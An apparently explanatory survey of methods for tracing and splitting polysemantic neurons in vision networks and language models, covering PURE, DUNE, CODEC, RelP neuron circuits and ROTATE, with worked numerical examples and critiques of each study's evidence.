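Splitting a neuron into virtual neurons doesn't change the network. If an active neuron takes its input directly from the layer below, its slope with respect to upstream unit i is the weight wᵢ. The unit's relevance is then its contribution, wᵢaᵢ, so PURE sorts images by the pattern of upstream contributions to the neuron's activation.

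### A neuron for letters and orcas

Neuron 1381 in ResNet-50 responds to printed letters and to orcas. Its relevance vectors fall into two groups, one from images of letters and the other from images of orcas. PURE also separated hairy dogs from mazes in neuron 2. In another neuron, it separated badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

Neurons 141 and 1177 seem to respond to three features each, so two clusters could not separate the features properly. K-means also returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, so it splits monosemantic neurons too. For neuron 160, which responds to seashores, the two clusters lie close together. The evidence that a neuron has two sets of inputs is therefore the distance between its clusters.

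A clean split shows only that different upstream units activate the neuron for each cluster, not that the features are unrelated. Orcas and printed letters are both often black and white, and a badger's face and a hot dog with ketchup and mustard both have stripes. A broader label might cover each pair, as Cammarata's V shape may do for cats and cars.

Dreyer and colleagues scored the splits with CLIP. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron, converted the crops into lists of numbers with CLIP's image encoder, and measured the distances between them. A good split has small distances within clusters and large ones between them. They compared PURE with two other ways of clustering the same images:

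| Method | What it clusters |
|---|---|
| PURE | Relevance of the units in the layer below |
| Activation-based | Activations of all the neurons in the same layer |
| DINOv2 | Features that a separate image model extracts from the crops |

PURE separated the images better than activation-based clustering in all three networks and with two to five clusters. It performed nearly as well as DINOv2. Distances between relevance vectors also correlated more closely with CLIP's distances than distances between activations did.

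This is probably because a layer's activations reflect the whole photograph, including parts that don't affect the neuron. For instance, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images also contain various aeroplanes and boats, so the activations differ even though the neuron is responding to the same thing. Relevance leaves out most of this variation because it includes only what contributes to the neuron's activation.

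CLIP is an imperfect way to evaluate the splits. Neuron 271 responds to triangular shapes, which appear in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method would score better for splitting this neuron, even though it arguably has one feature. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using human raters in future. PURE also fails when many of a neuron's top images come from one category, such as lacewings. Those images have such similar relevance vectors that they form one cluster, and all the remaining images go into the other.

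It's also unclear how many neurons need splitting. Clustering reduced the CLIP distances substantially for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, and Dreyer and colleagues infer that most are fairly monosemantic. But they describe three of the five neurons they picked at random as polysemantic. Five is a very small sample, and there is no agreed distance for deciding whether a neuron has one feature or two.

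The main gap is that Dreyer and colleagues did not ablate the upstream units. If they removed the units with the most relevance in the orca cluster, neuron 1381 should stop responding to orcas but still respond to letters. This result would show that the two sets of inputs are separate in the network, not only in the clustering.

### The contribution vector as a neuron embedding

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, arrived at nearly the same method from language models. A neuron embedding is the elementwise product of the values that a neuron receives and its input weights:

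e = (w₁a₁, w₂a₂, …, wₙaₙ)

This is the vector of contributions, the values the neuron computes just before adding them up. Unlike PURE's relevance, it doesn't become zero when a ReLU neuron is off.

Foote clustered these vectors for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using text that produced at least 75% of each neuron's maximum activation. The clustering starts with every example on its own and merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart, so it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. One neuron had six clusters. Another had almost 50 times as many examples of its common use as of its rare one, so someone reading a short list of top examples would probably miss the rare use.

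Including the weights made the clusters tighter. The median distance within clusters was 0.21 for neuron embeddings and 0.31 for the neuron's inputs alone, and the distances between clusters were 0.73 and 0.63, respectively. Foote attributes this to the weights filtering out information that the neuron doesn't use. But these distances appear to be computed separately in each representation, so they don't directly show that the embeddings sort the text more accurately. PURE's evaluation is stronger in this respect because it uses a separate model, CLIP.

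Identifying upstream units this way is also a problem in a language model, because the neuron reads from the residual stream, whose entries are not the outputs of individual units. Rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's output unchanged, once the normalisation steps are accounted for, but it would change the embedding. Suppose the input and the weights are both (1, 0). Their elementwise product is (1, 0), and N, the effective number of inputs, is 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both become (0.71, 0.71), the product is (0.5, 0.5) and N is 2. The product's entries sum to 1 either way. In ResNet-50, ReLUs act on each channel separately, so the channels are less arbitrary as units.

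### Inputs that act together or separately

Clustering helps to distinguish neurons that have the same average inputs. Suppose a neuron takes input from detectors for snouts, ears, wheels and windows, and makes these contributions from four images (the numbers are invented):

| Image | Snout | Ear | Wheel | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
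| Car 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each detector contributes 0.75 on average, so N calculated from the averages is 4. A neuron that received 0.75 from all four detectors on every image would also have N = 4, but its contribution vectors would form one cluster instead of the two in the table. The cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, is 0.8 between the dog images and 0 between any dog image and any car image. Only two detectors are active within each cluster, and N for each image is 3²/5, or 1.8.

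An analyst should therefore report both the number of well-separated clusters and the value of N within each. Inputs in the same cluster act together, as they would in a conjunction, although the bias determines whether the neuron activates only when all of them are present. Several clusters mean that different inputs activate the neuron on different occasions, but those inputs may still carry versions of one feature. For example, InceptionV1's detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads would form two clusters in the neuron they feed.

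Choosing the images that activate a neuron most can hide this difference. For example, the earlier two-feature neuron with a bias of 0 fires for either feature but more strongly for both. If the features often occur together, the most activating images will all contain both, and their contributions will form one cluster. An analyst might then conclude that the neuron needs both features. Images with weaker activations would show that either one is enough.

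Like N, the clusters can miss polysemanticity that begins further upstream. If a neuron gets its input from a single polysemantic unit, its contribution vectors all have the same direction and form one cluster. The published version of PURE compares contributions only from the layer below. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that future work cluster relevance over the whole path, which could separate the features at the layer where their paths diverge.

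### Turning clusters into real units

Later methods build the split into the network, so that an analyst can ablate one part of a neuron and leave the rest intact. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits a channel that matters to two known image categories by adding a layer with one channel for each category's feature. These channels overlap, so their sum includes part of the original activation twice, and a third channel with a weight of −1 subtracts the excess. The method needs category labels, and the third channel has no clear meaning.

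*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements by clustering contribution vectors and dividing the neuron's weights among subunits, one per cluster. It scales the vectors to the same length, so the clusters depend on which upstream units contributed, not on how strongly the neuron fired. The clustering algorithm sets the number of clusters and can leave out ambiguous images. If an upstream unit clearly matters more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets all of the weight from that unit. If it matters most to several clusters, their subunits split the weight equally, and if no clusters stand out, all the subunits do.

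Suppose the neuron in the table has a weight of 1 from each of the four detectors and a bias of −1. DUNE would assign the snout and ear weights to a dog subunit and the wheel and window weights to a car subunit, each with a bias of −0.5. On Dog 1, the dog subunit outputs 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the car subunit outputs −0.5. These add up to 2, the neuron's original pre-activation. The subunits must be added before the ReLU, because applying it to each one first would change the −0.5 to 0 and make the sum 2.5.

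Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits were at least as monosemantic as those from the best existing methods on several models, including DINOv2. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, DUNE adds no reconstruction error, because any division of a neuron's weights reproduces the neuron exactly. Even a split that paired snouts with wheels and ears with windows would do this, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that a split is correct. The evidence has to come from what the subunits respond to and what happens when one is removed.

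### A score for polysemanticity

It would be useful to know which neurons are worth splitting before tracing them. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, proposed a score for this and calculated it for channels in layer3 and layer4, the last two of ResNet-50's four main stages. They took the 50 image patches that activated each channel most, converted them into lists of numbers with CLIP and sorted them into two to five clusters. The score combines three measurements:

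| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| S | How tight and well separated the clusters are |
| Q | How closely the clusters match the image categories |
| D | How clearly CLIP prefers one text label for each cluster over the next best |

Even random data gives some clusters, so Gupta and Kumar compared each measurement with 20 randomised versions. They subtracted the random average, divided by the random spread and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three numbers:

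PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

The chance score is therefore 0.5³, or 0.125, and a score is high only if all three parts are high. Gupta and Kumar's results table lists an AUROC of 0.987 for separating real layer4 channels from random ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Their text once gives the same result as 0.599, which looks like an error because they describe the separation as excellent.

A more serious problem is that the random data used as a comparison for S should have exactly the same clusters as the real data. Gupta and Kumar created the random data by rotating all of a channel's patch vectors together. As they note, rotation preserves distances, and S depends only on distances. Ŝ should therefore be close to 0.5 for every channel, but they report that Ŝ alone separates real channels from random ones perfectly. The spread of the random scores should be almost zero, so dividing by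 it could turn trivial differences, such as those from k-means' random starting points, into large ones. Whatever the cause, a high Ŝ is not good evidence of real clusters.

D is also weaker than its name, "open-vocabulary distinctness", suggests. It compares the best and second-best labels for each cluster, but not the clusters with each other. Two clusters would score well even if CLIP clearly labeled both "dog".

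The rankings are fairly unstable too. Using 30 patches per channel instead of 50 gives a ranking that correlates at only 0.41 with the original. Changing CLIP's text encoder gives D scores that correlate at about 0.21 with the original scores.

### Patch swaps and the effect of depth

Gupta and Kumar then tested whether the clusters affect activation. For ten high-scoring layer4 channels, they replaced the patch that activated the channel most in an image and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same cluster raised activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range. A patch from a different cluster of the same channel, or from an unrelated neuron, lowered it. Putting a matching patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect at the original position.

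The drop after a swap between clusters is surprising. If the channel responds to either of two features independently, a strong example of one should activate it about as well as a strong example of the other. The drop may occur because the channel also uses the surrounding image, which no longer matches the new patch. If so, the clusters differ partly in their context. The test changes the image and not the upstream units, so it can't show which inputs carry each feature.

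Scores were much higher in layer4 than in layer3, with the median layer4 channel scoring higher than three quarters of layer3 channels. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth as networks pack complex concepts into fewer neurons.

This doesn't show that deeper neurons are more often multimodal, because the index doesn't measure upstream inputs. A deep neuron that copies one polysemantic unit could have a high score with only one substantial input, while a neuron that activates only when wheels and handlebars appear together could have a low score with two substantial inputs.

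The finding is also inconclusive about polysemanticity. Layer4 is next to the category scores, so its channels tend to respond to whole objects and object parts, which match categories and have names. This raises Q and D, whereas a layer3 channel that responds to two unrelated textures would score low on both. The finding is also limited to two stages of one network. It is safer to conclude that the responses of later channels divide more readily into groups that people can name.

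### Noise on the way to the pixels

Neither PURE nor the index reaches the first layer. An analyst can continue a trace by running the backward pass from the neuron to the pixels, but in a deep network the result often looks like random speckle.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that much of this noise comes from hard on/off decisions. A unit passes the whole backward signal if it is barely above its threshold and nothing if it is barely below. The gradient can therefore jump when the output doesn't, as in the hand-traced network. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each with the value 1. Ignoring biases, gradients of (5, −4) and (−4, 5) both give an output of 1, so a tiny change in the image could switch between them. This would swap the credit that gradient times input gives the two pixels, even though the output stays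 the same. Ordinary training does little to prevent this.

In early versions of the paper, Satkiewicz and colleagues call their remedy "excitation pullbacks". The forward pass stays the same, but in the backward pass they replace each ReLU's slope of 0 or 1 with a soft gate:

g(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/0.3))

Here z is the unit's pre-activation, and the gate takes the place of the slope in the earlier path formula. The table shows the combined gates for a path through three units:

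| Pre-activations along the path | Ordinary gradient | Soft gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1, 1, −0.03 | 0 | 0.44 |

Soft gates weaken paths whose units are barely on and partly restore paths that one weak unit blocks, which makes the trace less sensitive to small changes in the image. They also soften max pooling, which otherwise sends the whole backward signal to the position with the largest value.

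Softening can also give weight to features that have no effect on the neuron. In the original hand-traced network, where h₃ has no threshold, cats reach m through two paths that cancel. For an image with handlebars, wheels and a faint cat, written (1, 1, 0.2), the pre-activations of h₂ and h₃ are 1.2 and 0.2, so their gates are 0.98 and 0.66. The cat's total weight becomes 0.8 × 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.66, or about 0.26, although the cat has no effect on m. Real networks contain many cancelling paths, so softening may make the picture clearer but the trace less accurate. One should check any feature that appears only after softening by removing it from the image.

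The early evidence came from a visual comparison by Satkiewicz and colleagues of pictures from ResNet-50, VGG11 and DenseNet121, using one random image from each of five categories. The soft gates produced recognisable shapes instead of the speckle seen with ordinary gradients, and values between about 0.15 and 0.5 worked as well as 0.3. The effect was harder to obtain with a newer set of ResNet-50 weights. Satkiewicz and colleagues described these contributions as preliminary and partly speculative.

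A later revision tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a vision transformer in place of DenseNet121. It compared ordinary gradients with soft ones in four attribution procedures, using five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. Soft gradients did better in 46 of 60 comparisons. This is much stronger evidence than the pictures, though the traces started from category scores. Traces could start from a hidden neuron instead, but that would need separate tests.

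The most striking pictures come from a different procedure, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction of the soft gradient. After ten steps towards "ostrich", ostrich-like necks and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostriches. These pictures show what would increase the ostrich score, not what produced the score in the original photograph. The single backward pass is the relevant result for tracing an existing activation.

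### Contributions to the network's output

CODEC, short for "contribution decomposition", mainly works in the other direction, from hidden units towards the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how much each ResNet-50 channel contributed to the score of the network's top category for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions.

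A sparse autoencoder then rewrote each image's list of contributions as a sum of a few "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together. PURE puts each image in one cluster, whereas CODEC can use several modes for the same image. This would suit a neuron that sometimes receives two features at once and sometimes only one. On average, the autoencoders reproduced about 85% of the variation in the contributions.

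Measuring channels by their contributions gave different results from measuring them by their activations. Only a small share of channels contributed much to any one decision, and this share shrank in later layers. In early layers, channels that contributed strongly to the top category at some positions also contributed strongly against it at others. These two effects were less correlated in later layers. Activations don't distinguish between them, because a highly active channel may be suppressing the output.

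Melander and colleagues tested the modes by ablation. For each category, they found the mode that best matched its images and removed that mode's main channels. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on the spiders and left other categories largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little besides the spiders. Modes from contributions worked better for this than modes from activations. Contributions also worked better than activations on a vision transformer, although their effects there were weaker.

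This is the causal test that PURE lacks, but it measures effects on the output. A channel can strongly affect the "black widow" score without feeding a given hidden neuron. To study a multimodal neuron, an analyst could use that neuron's pre-activation as the target instead of the category score, and look for modes among its upstream units. Melander and colleagues did not try this in ResNet-50. They also kept only positive contributions when finding modes, which in the hand-traced network would discard the cat detector h₃, because it only inhibits m.

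CODEC can continue to the pixels. For each pixel xᵢ, the calculation keeps only the paths that pass through the channels h in a mode:

Cᵢ = xᵢ × sum over h of (∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂xᵢ)

Here y is the output. Two modes associated with violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures from other categories. This usefully separates the visual evidence that reaches the output by different routes. However, the maps use gradient times input, which is usually noisy, and Melander and colleagues smoothed them, increased their contrast and dropped negative values before display. They then used each map as a mask over the photograph, so any visible object parts come from the photograph.

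Melander and colleagues' study of the retina comes closest to tracing multimodal neurons. They applied CODEC to three-layer networks that predict how retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, respond to natural scenes. Each output represents one cell, and the first two layers have only eight channels each. Different modes drove the same cell at different times. When several modes were active at once, the light pattern the cell was most sensitive to depended on the combination. For example, it could change from a bright centre with a dark surround to an oriented stripe. The researchers calculated the modes from how unexpected the whole group's response was, then matched them to individual cells by correlation. Removing a mode's channels and measuring the change in one cell's response would test the connection directly.

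## Tracing language-model neurons back to the input tokens

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 take input from the layer just below them, so an analyst could list all their upstream units. A neuron in a transformer can take input directly from every earlier layer, because each layer adds its output to the same running sum.

This sum, the residual stream, is a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token's position, and it starts as that token's embedding. Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, and then an MLP, the block that contains the neurons, computes its output from the stream at that position alone and adds it. Because layers only add to the stream, a layer can cancel an earlier layer's output only by adding the opposite values.

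Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. A neuron in layer 20, counting from 0, can therefore receive direct input from 286,720 neurons at its own position, and from many more at earlier positions through attention.

### The effective weight between two neurons

Each neuron j has a list of output weights, oⱼ, with one entry for each number in the stream. It multiplies this list by its activation hⱼ and adds the result to the stream. A later neuron has a matching list of input weights, w. It reads the stream r by taking a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term for each thing that was added to it:

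w·r = w·e + h₁(w·o₁) + h₂(w·o₂) + … + w·(attention outputs)

Here e is the token's embedding. The effective weight from neuron j is w·oⱼ, and its contribution is hⱼ times that.

Suppose the stream has three numbers and a neuron reads it with weights (0.5, 1, 1). An earlier neuron that writes (1, 2, 0) has an effective weight of 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5. One that writes (0, −1, 1) has an effective weight of 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, even though it changes two of the numbers that the later neuron reads. Rotating the stream's coordinates doesn't change a dot product, so effective weights avoid the problem that affected Foote's neuron embeddings.

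Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons can't all write in orthogonal directions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.016. Most earlier neurons therefore have a small, nonzero effective weight on any later one, even if the connection does nothing useful.

Normalization complicates this calculation. Before an attention or MLP block reads the stream, the model divides it by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. Suppose the stream has two numbers, neuron A has written 3 to the first, neuron B has written 4 to the second, and a later neuron reads only the first. The root mean square is 3.54, so the later neuron receives 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. Removing B lowers the root mean square to 2.12 and raises the input to 1.41. B's effective weight is 0, so the weight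 and contribution tests don't count it as upstream, but the ablation test shows that it inhibits the later neuron.

An attention head multiplies what it reads from an earlier position by a fixed matrix M and an attention strength A. Ignoring normalization, the effective weight through the head is A × (w·Moⱼ). M is the same for every text, but A depends on the tokens, so two neurons at different positions can have a strong connection in one sentence and almost none in another.

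### Gated neurons multiply two sums

Llama and most other current language models use gated neurons, which have two lists of input weights. A gated neuron takes two dot products with the normalized stream x and multiplies them:

g = w_gate·x

u = w_in·x

h = Swish(g) × u

Swish(g) is g / (1 + e^(−g)). It is close to g when g is large and positive, close to 0 when g is large and negative, and slightly negative when g is moderately negative. Gemma models use a similar function.

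Each upstream unit now has two effective weights, one for the gate g and one for the linear input u. Contributions still add up within g and within u, but not in the neuron's activation. Suppose unit A contributes 2 to the gate and unit B contributes 3 to the linear input:

| Active units | g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
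| Both | 2 | 3 | 5.28 |

This neuron detects a conjunction without a bias, whereas the two-feature ReLU neuron needed a bias of −1. Removing either unit eliminates the whole activation of 5.28, so ablation attributes the full amount to each unit.

A gated neuron can also have a strongly negative activation. If B contributes −3 instead of 3, the activation is −5.28 and the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream instead of adding them. Researchers therefore often describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

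### What gated neurons read and write

The same dot products can be used to compare a neuron's inputs with its own output. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 language models by the cosine similarities between their three lists of weights. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size exceeded 0.5, which gives six classes:

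| Output compared with linear input | Output aligned with gate | Output not aligned with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose one direction in the stream represents the prediction that the next word is "review", and another that it is a verb. An enrichment neuron detects the "review" direction and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron detects it and subtracts some. A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens "review" only if its gate also detects the verb direction. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that it doesn't read.

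In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's linear input and output weights was positive in early layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early enrichment neurons build up the model's representation of a concept, as a first step in recalling facts about it. The classification needs no data, but the cut-off is permissive because at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the output's squared length lies along the input direction.

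Enrichment and depletion can make a later neuron look more multimodal than it is. Suppose the embedding supplies 1 unit of the "review" direction, an enrichment neuron adds 0.5 and a depletion neuron subtracts 1. A later neuron that reads this direction has three upstream sources, and N, the effective number of inputs, is 2.5² / 2.25, or about 2.8. But all three sources contribute to the same feature, leaving a net 0.5 units of it.

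Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose gate and linear input weights are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept. They call this "double checking". Such a neuron needs two separate signals, but both are evidence for the same concept, so it can be multimodal and still monosemantic.

### An attribution rule for neuron circuits

Researchers who trace circuits in language models have mostly used whole attention heads and MLPs, or learned features such as those of sparse autoencoders, because they expected neurons to be too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) challenges this expectation. It argues that earlier comparisons wrongly treated each entry of an MLP's output as a neuron. These entries are coordinates of the residual stream, and they mix the outputs of all the neurons in the layer. The paper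 instead uses the activations h, before the output weights mix them.

They also changed the attribution method from integrated gradients to RelP, short for "relevance patching", which another group developed at the same time. RelP is gradient times input with a modified backward pass. The model runs forward as usual, and RelP then holds several quantities fixed at their values for that text:

| Part of the model | What RelP does in the backward pass |
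|---|---|
| Normalization | Fixes the number that divides the stream |
| Attention | Fixes the attention strengths |
| Swish | Fixes the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) that multiplies g |
| Product of gate and linear input | Halves the gradient |

A neuron's score is its activation times the modified slope of the target, such as the model's score for a particular next word. If there is a second text for comparison, the difference between the neuron's activations on the two texts is used instead of the activation.

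The halving corrects for double-counting. In the example with units A and B, the fixed Swish factor is 0.88. Ordinary gradient times input gives A a credit of 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28 and gives B the same, so the credits add up to twice the activation. Halving them gives each unit 2.64, so they add up to the activation of 5.28. Without this correction, credit would double at each gated layer, and a path through ten such layers would receive 1,024 times too much.

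However, the equal split is a convention. Whatever the text, the units that feed the gate share half of the credit, and the units that feed the linear input share the other half. If a gate stays wide open on every text, the units that hold it open still get half the credit, even though they act like a bias.

Fixing the other quantities also hides some upstream influences. In the normalization example, the trace does not count the reduction B causes in the later neuron's input. Similarly, the trace can show what information an attention head moved from "Dallas", but it does not count the effect of a neuron that made the head attend to "Dallas" instead of "capital".

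### Choosing the edges

Finding neurons that affect the output doesn't show how they affect one another. Arora and colleagues therefore apply the same rule between pairs of neurons. For a source neuron s and a target neuron t, they calculate how much of t's activation comes from s, then multiply that share by t's own score:

flow from s to t = (hₛ × slope of hₜ with respect to hₛ) / hₜ × score of t

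If neuron s supplies 1.2 of neuron t's activation of 2, and t contributes 0.5 to the output score, the flow is (1.2 / 2) × 0.5 = 0.3. The method blocks paths that pass through other neurons, so it measures only direct connections. Paths through attention remain, so an edge can run from a neuron at one token to a neuron at a later token.

They tested the edges on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose, for example, "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept the strongest edges between them. About 100,000 edges preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. The direct edges did better than edges that included indirect paths or came from integrated gradients.

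This averages about 100 incoming edges per neuron, so a neuron in this circuit typically has far more inputs than the few an analyst would name. Some of these edges may be redundant, because the method adds them in order of size without checking whether each is needed.

### Circuit size and faithfulness

To find how many neurons a circuit needs, Arora and colleagues used four types of sentence from the same agreement task. For each type, they calculated scores on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the circuits on 40 others. The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated

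faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m with every neuron averaged) / (m of the full model − m with every neuron averaged)

For example, if the full model scores 5, the fully averaged model scores 1 and the circuit scores 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A second measure, called "completeness", averages the neurons inside the circuit and leaves the rest intact. A perfect circuit scores 0. This measure is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients. It helps detect backup neurons, which could sustain the behaviour when the circuit is averaged.

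Circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect on both measures. Circuits made from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from MLP outputs. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, circuits still needed somewhat fewer sparse autoencoder features than neurons. RelP eliminated this difference and needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, where MLP activations were competitive with autoencoder features.

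This is good evidence that neuron circuits can be as small as autoencoder circuits, at least for this task. But RelP helped the neurons more than the autoencoders. It slightly improved results for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs but not for those trained on the residual stream, so autoencoder circuits might again be smaller with a different attribution method.

The 200 neurons are also only enough to choose between two verb forms in an otherwise working model, not to write the whole sentence. The averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The attention heads also keep running.

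### From "Austin" back to "Dallas"

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to link Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. They took the sum of the model's five highest next-token scores as the target and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of it. They had already excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions, which is reasonable, since the activity of such neurons gives little information about this question.

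The trace found 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, shown here from the output backwards:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples of what members respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | Words ending in "un" |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | "Is" in text about state capitals |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
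| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | "Capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | "State" in English; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Houston; various places in Texas |

The trace ends at layer 0, which has no neurons before it. Its neurons get their input from the token embeddings, either directly or through the first attention layer. The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found by using learned features in a different model.

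To test each group, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Every group except "state" changed the top answer in the way its label suggests. The state neurons may have no effect because other neurons can have the same function. Single ablations miss alternative inputs for the same reason.

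Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had an unusually large effect. For most of 50 questions about different states, changing its activation to between zero and double its original value flipped the top answer from the capital to the state. This suggests that the neuron helps the model get from the state to its capital.

These tests are evidence that the groups affect the answer, but not that the groups are connected to each other. If the Dallas neurons drive the Texas neurons, suppressing the Dallas neurons should reduce the Texas neurons' activation, but Arora and colleagues measured only the final answer. They also chose a separate factor for each group, which makes it easier to find one that works.

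### Splitting a neuron's weights with ROTATE

RelP can identify a neuron that affects an answer, but the neuron may respond to several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weights into directions that each represent one concept. Unlike PURE and DUNE, ROTATE doesn't need example inputs.

ROTATE relies on the model's output layer, which has a direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a neuron's weights with each of these directions gives a score for every token. A neuron tied to one concept should have extreme scores for a few related tokens and scores near zero for the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

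kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

where z is a token's score. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If one token in every 1,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 995. If a second concept doubles the number of high-scoring tokens, it falls to about 495, so separating the two concepts raises it again.

The assumption has some support. In two language models, earlier researchers had identified neurons that each promote a single concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other.

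For a neuron's weights w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimizes

−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cosine similarity of v and w

The first part favours directions tied to a few tokens, and the second keeps v close to the original weights. λ sets the balance between them. Avrahamy and colleagues call each direction that ROTATE finds a "vocabulary channel". After finding one, ROTATE hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times. Different random starting points gave similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

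Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it is a gated neuron with two uses. It activates positively on technical text about negative and positive quantities, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One channel in its gate weights matches "negative" and another matches "until", so the gate opens for both kinds of text. The linear input is positive for the first kind and negative for the second, which determines the sign of the activation. The output weights promote different words in each case.

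Avrahamy and colleagues tested channels from 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One test had a language model write 40 sentences that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't, then checked whether the first set activated the neuron more. In the other test, a language model saw a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five. For comparison, they took the sparse autoencoder features that best matched each neuron's weights:

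| Test | ROTATE | Better autoencoder method | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels whose descriptions predict activation | 46–71% | 34–49% | 17–25% |
| Texts matched to the right description | 49–60% | 41–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every layer, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the first test. The second comparison also gives ROTATE an advantage, because ROTATE searched for up to 50 channels per neuron while the autoencoder methods used 15 features.

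They also removed individual channels from the gate weights. Removing the channel that best matched a text reduced the neuron's activation to near zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. This result is partly built into the test, because the deleted channel was chosen for being the direction most aligned with the text. The sentence-writing test is better evidence, since it uses new text.

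ROTATE can only find concepts that line up with words in the vocabulary, so it misses, for example, neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence. It also doesn't show which upstream neurons supply the concepts a neuron reads. An analyst could find these upstream neurons by taking the dot product of each channel with the output weights of earlier neurons, which would give a separate effective weight for each concept. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest using ROTATE to find circuits as future work.

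### Whether a small circuit is an understandable one

Circuit size counts neurons and features equally, although a neuron may take much longer to interpret than a feature. The possible combinations of meanings multiply along a chain of polysemantic neurons, so a circuit of only 200 such neurons could be impossible to follow.

Tracing one text at a time makes this easier because Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The analyst needs to know only what each neuron is doing on that text, and the flows into the neuron provide some evidence of this.

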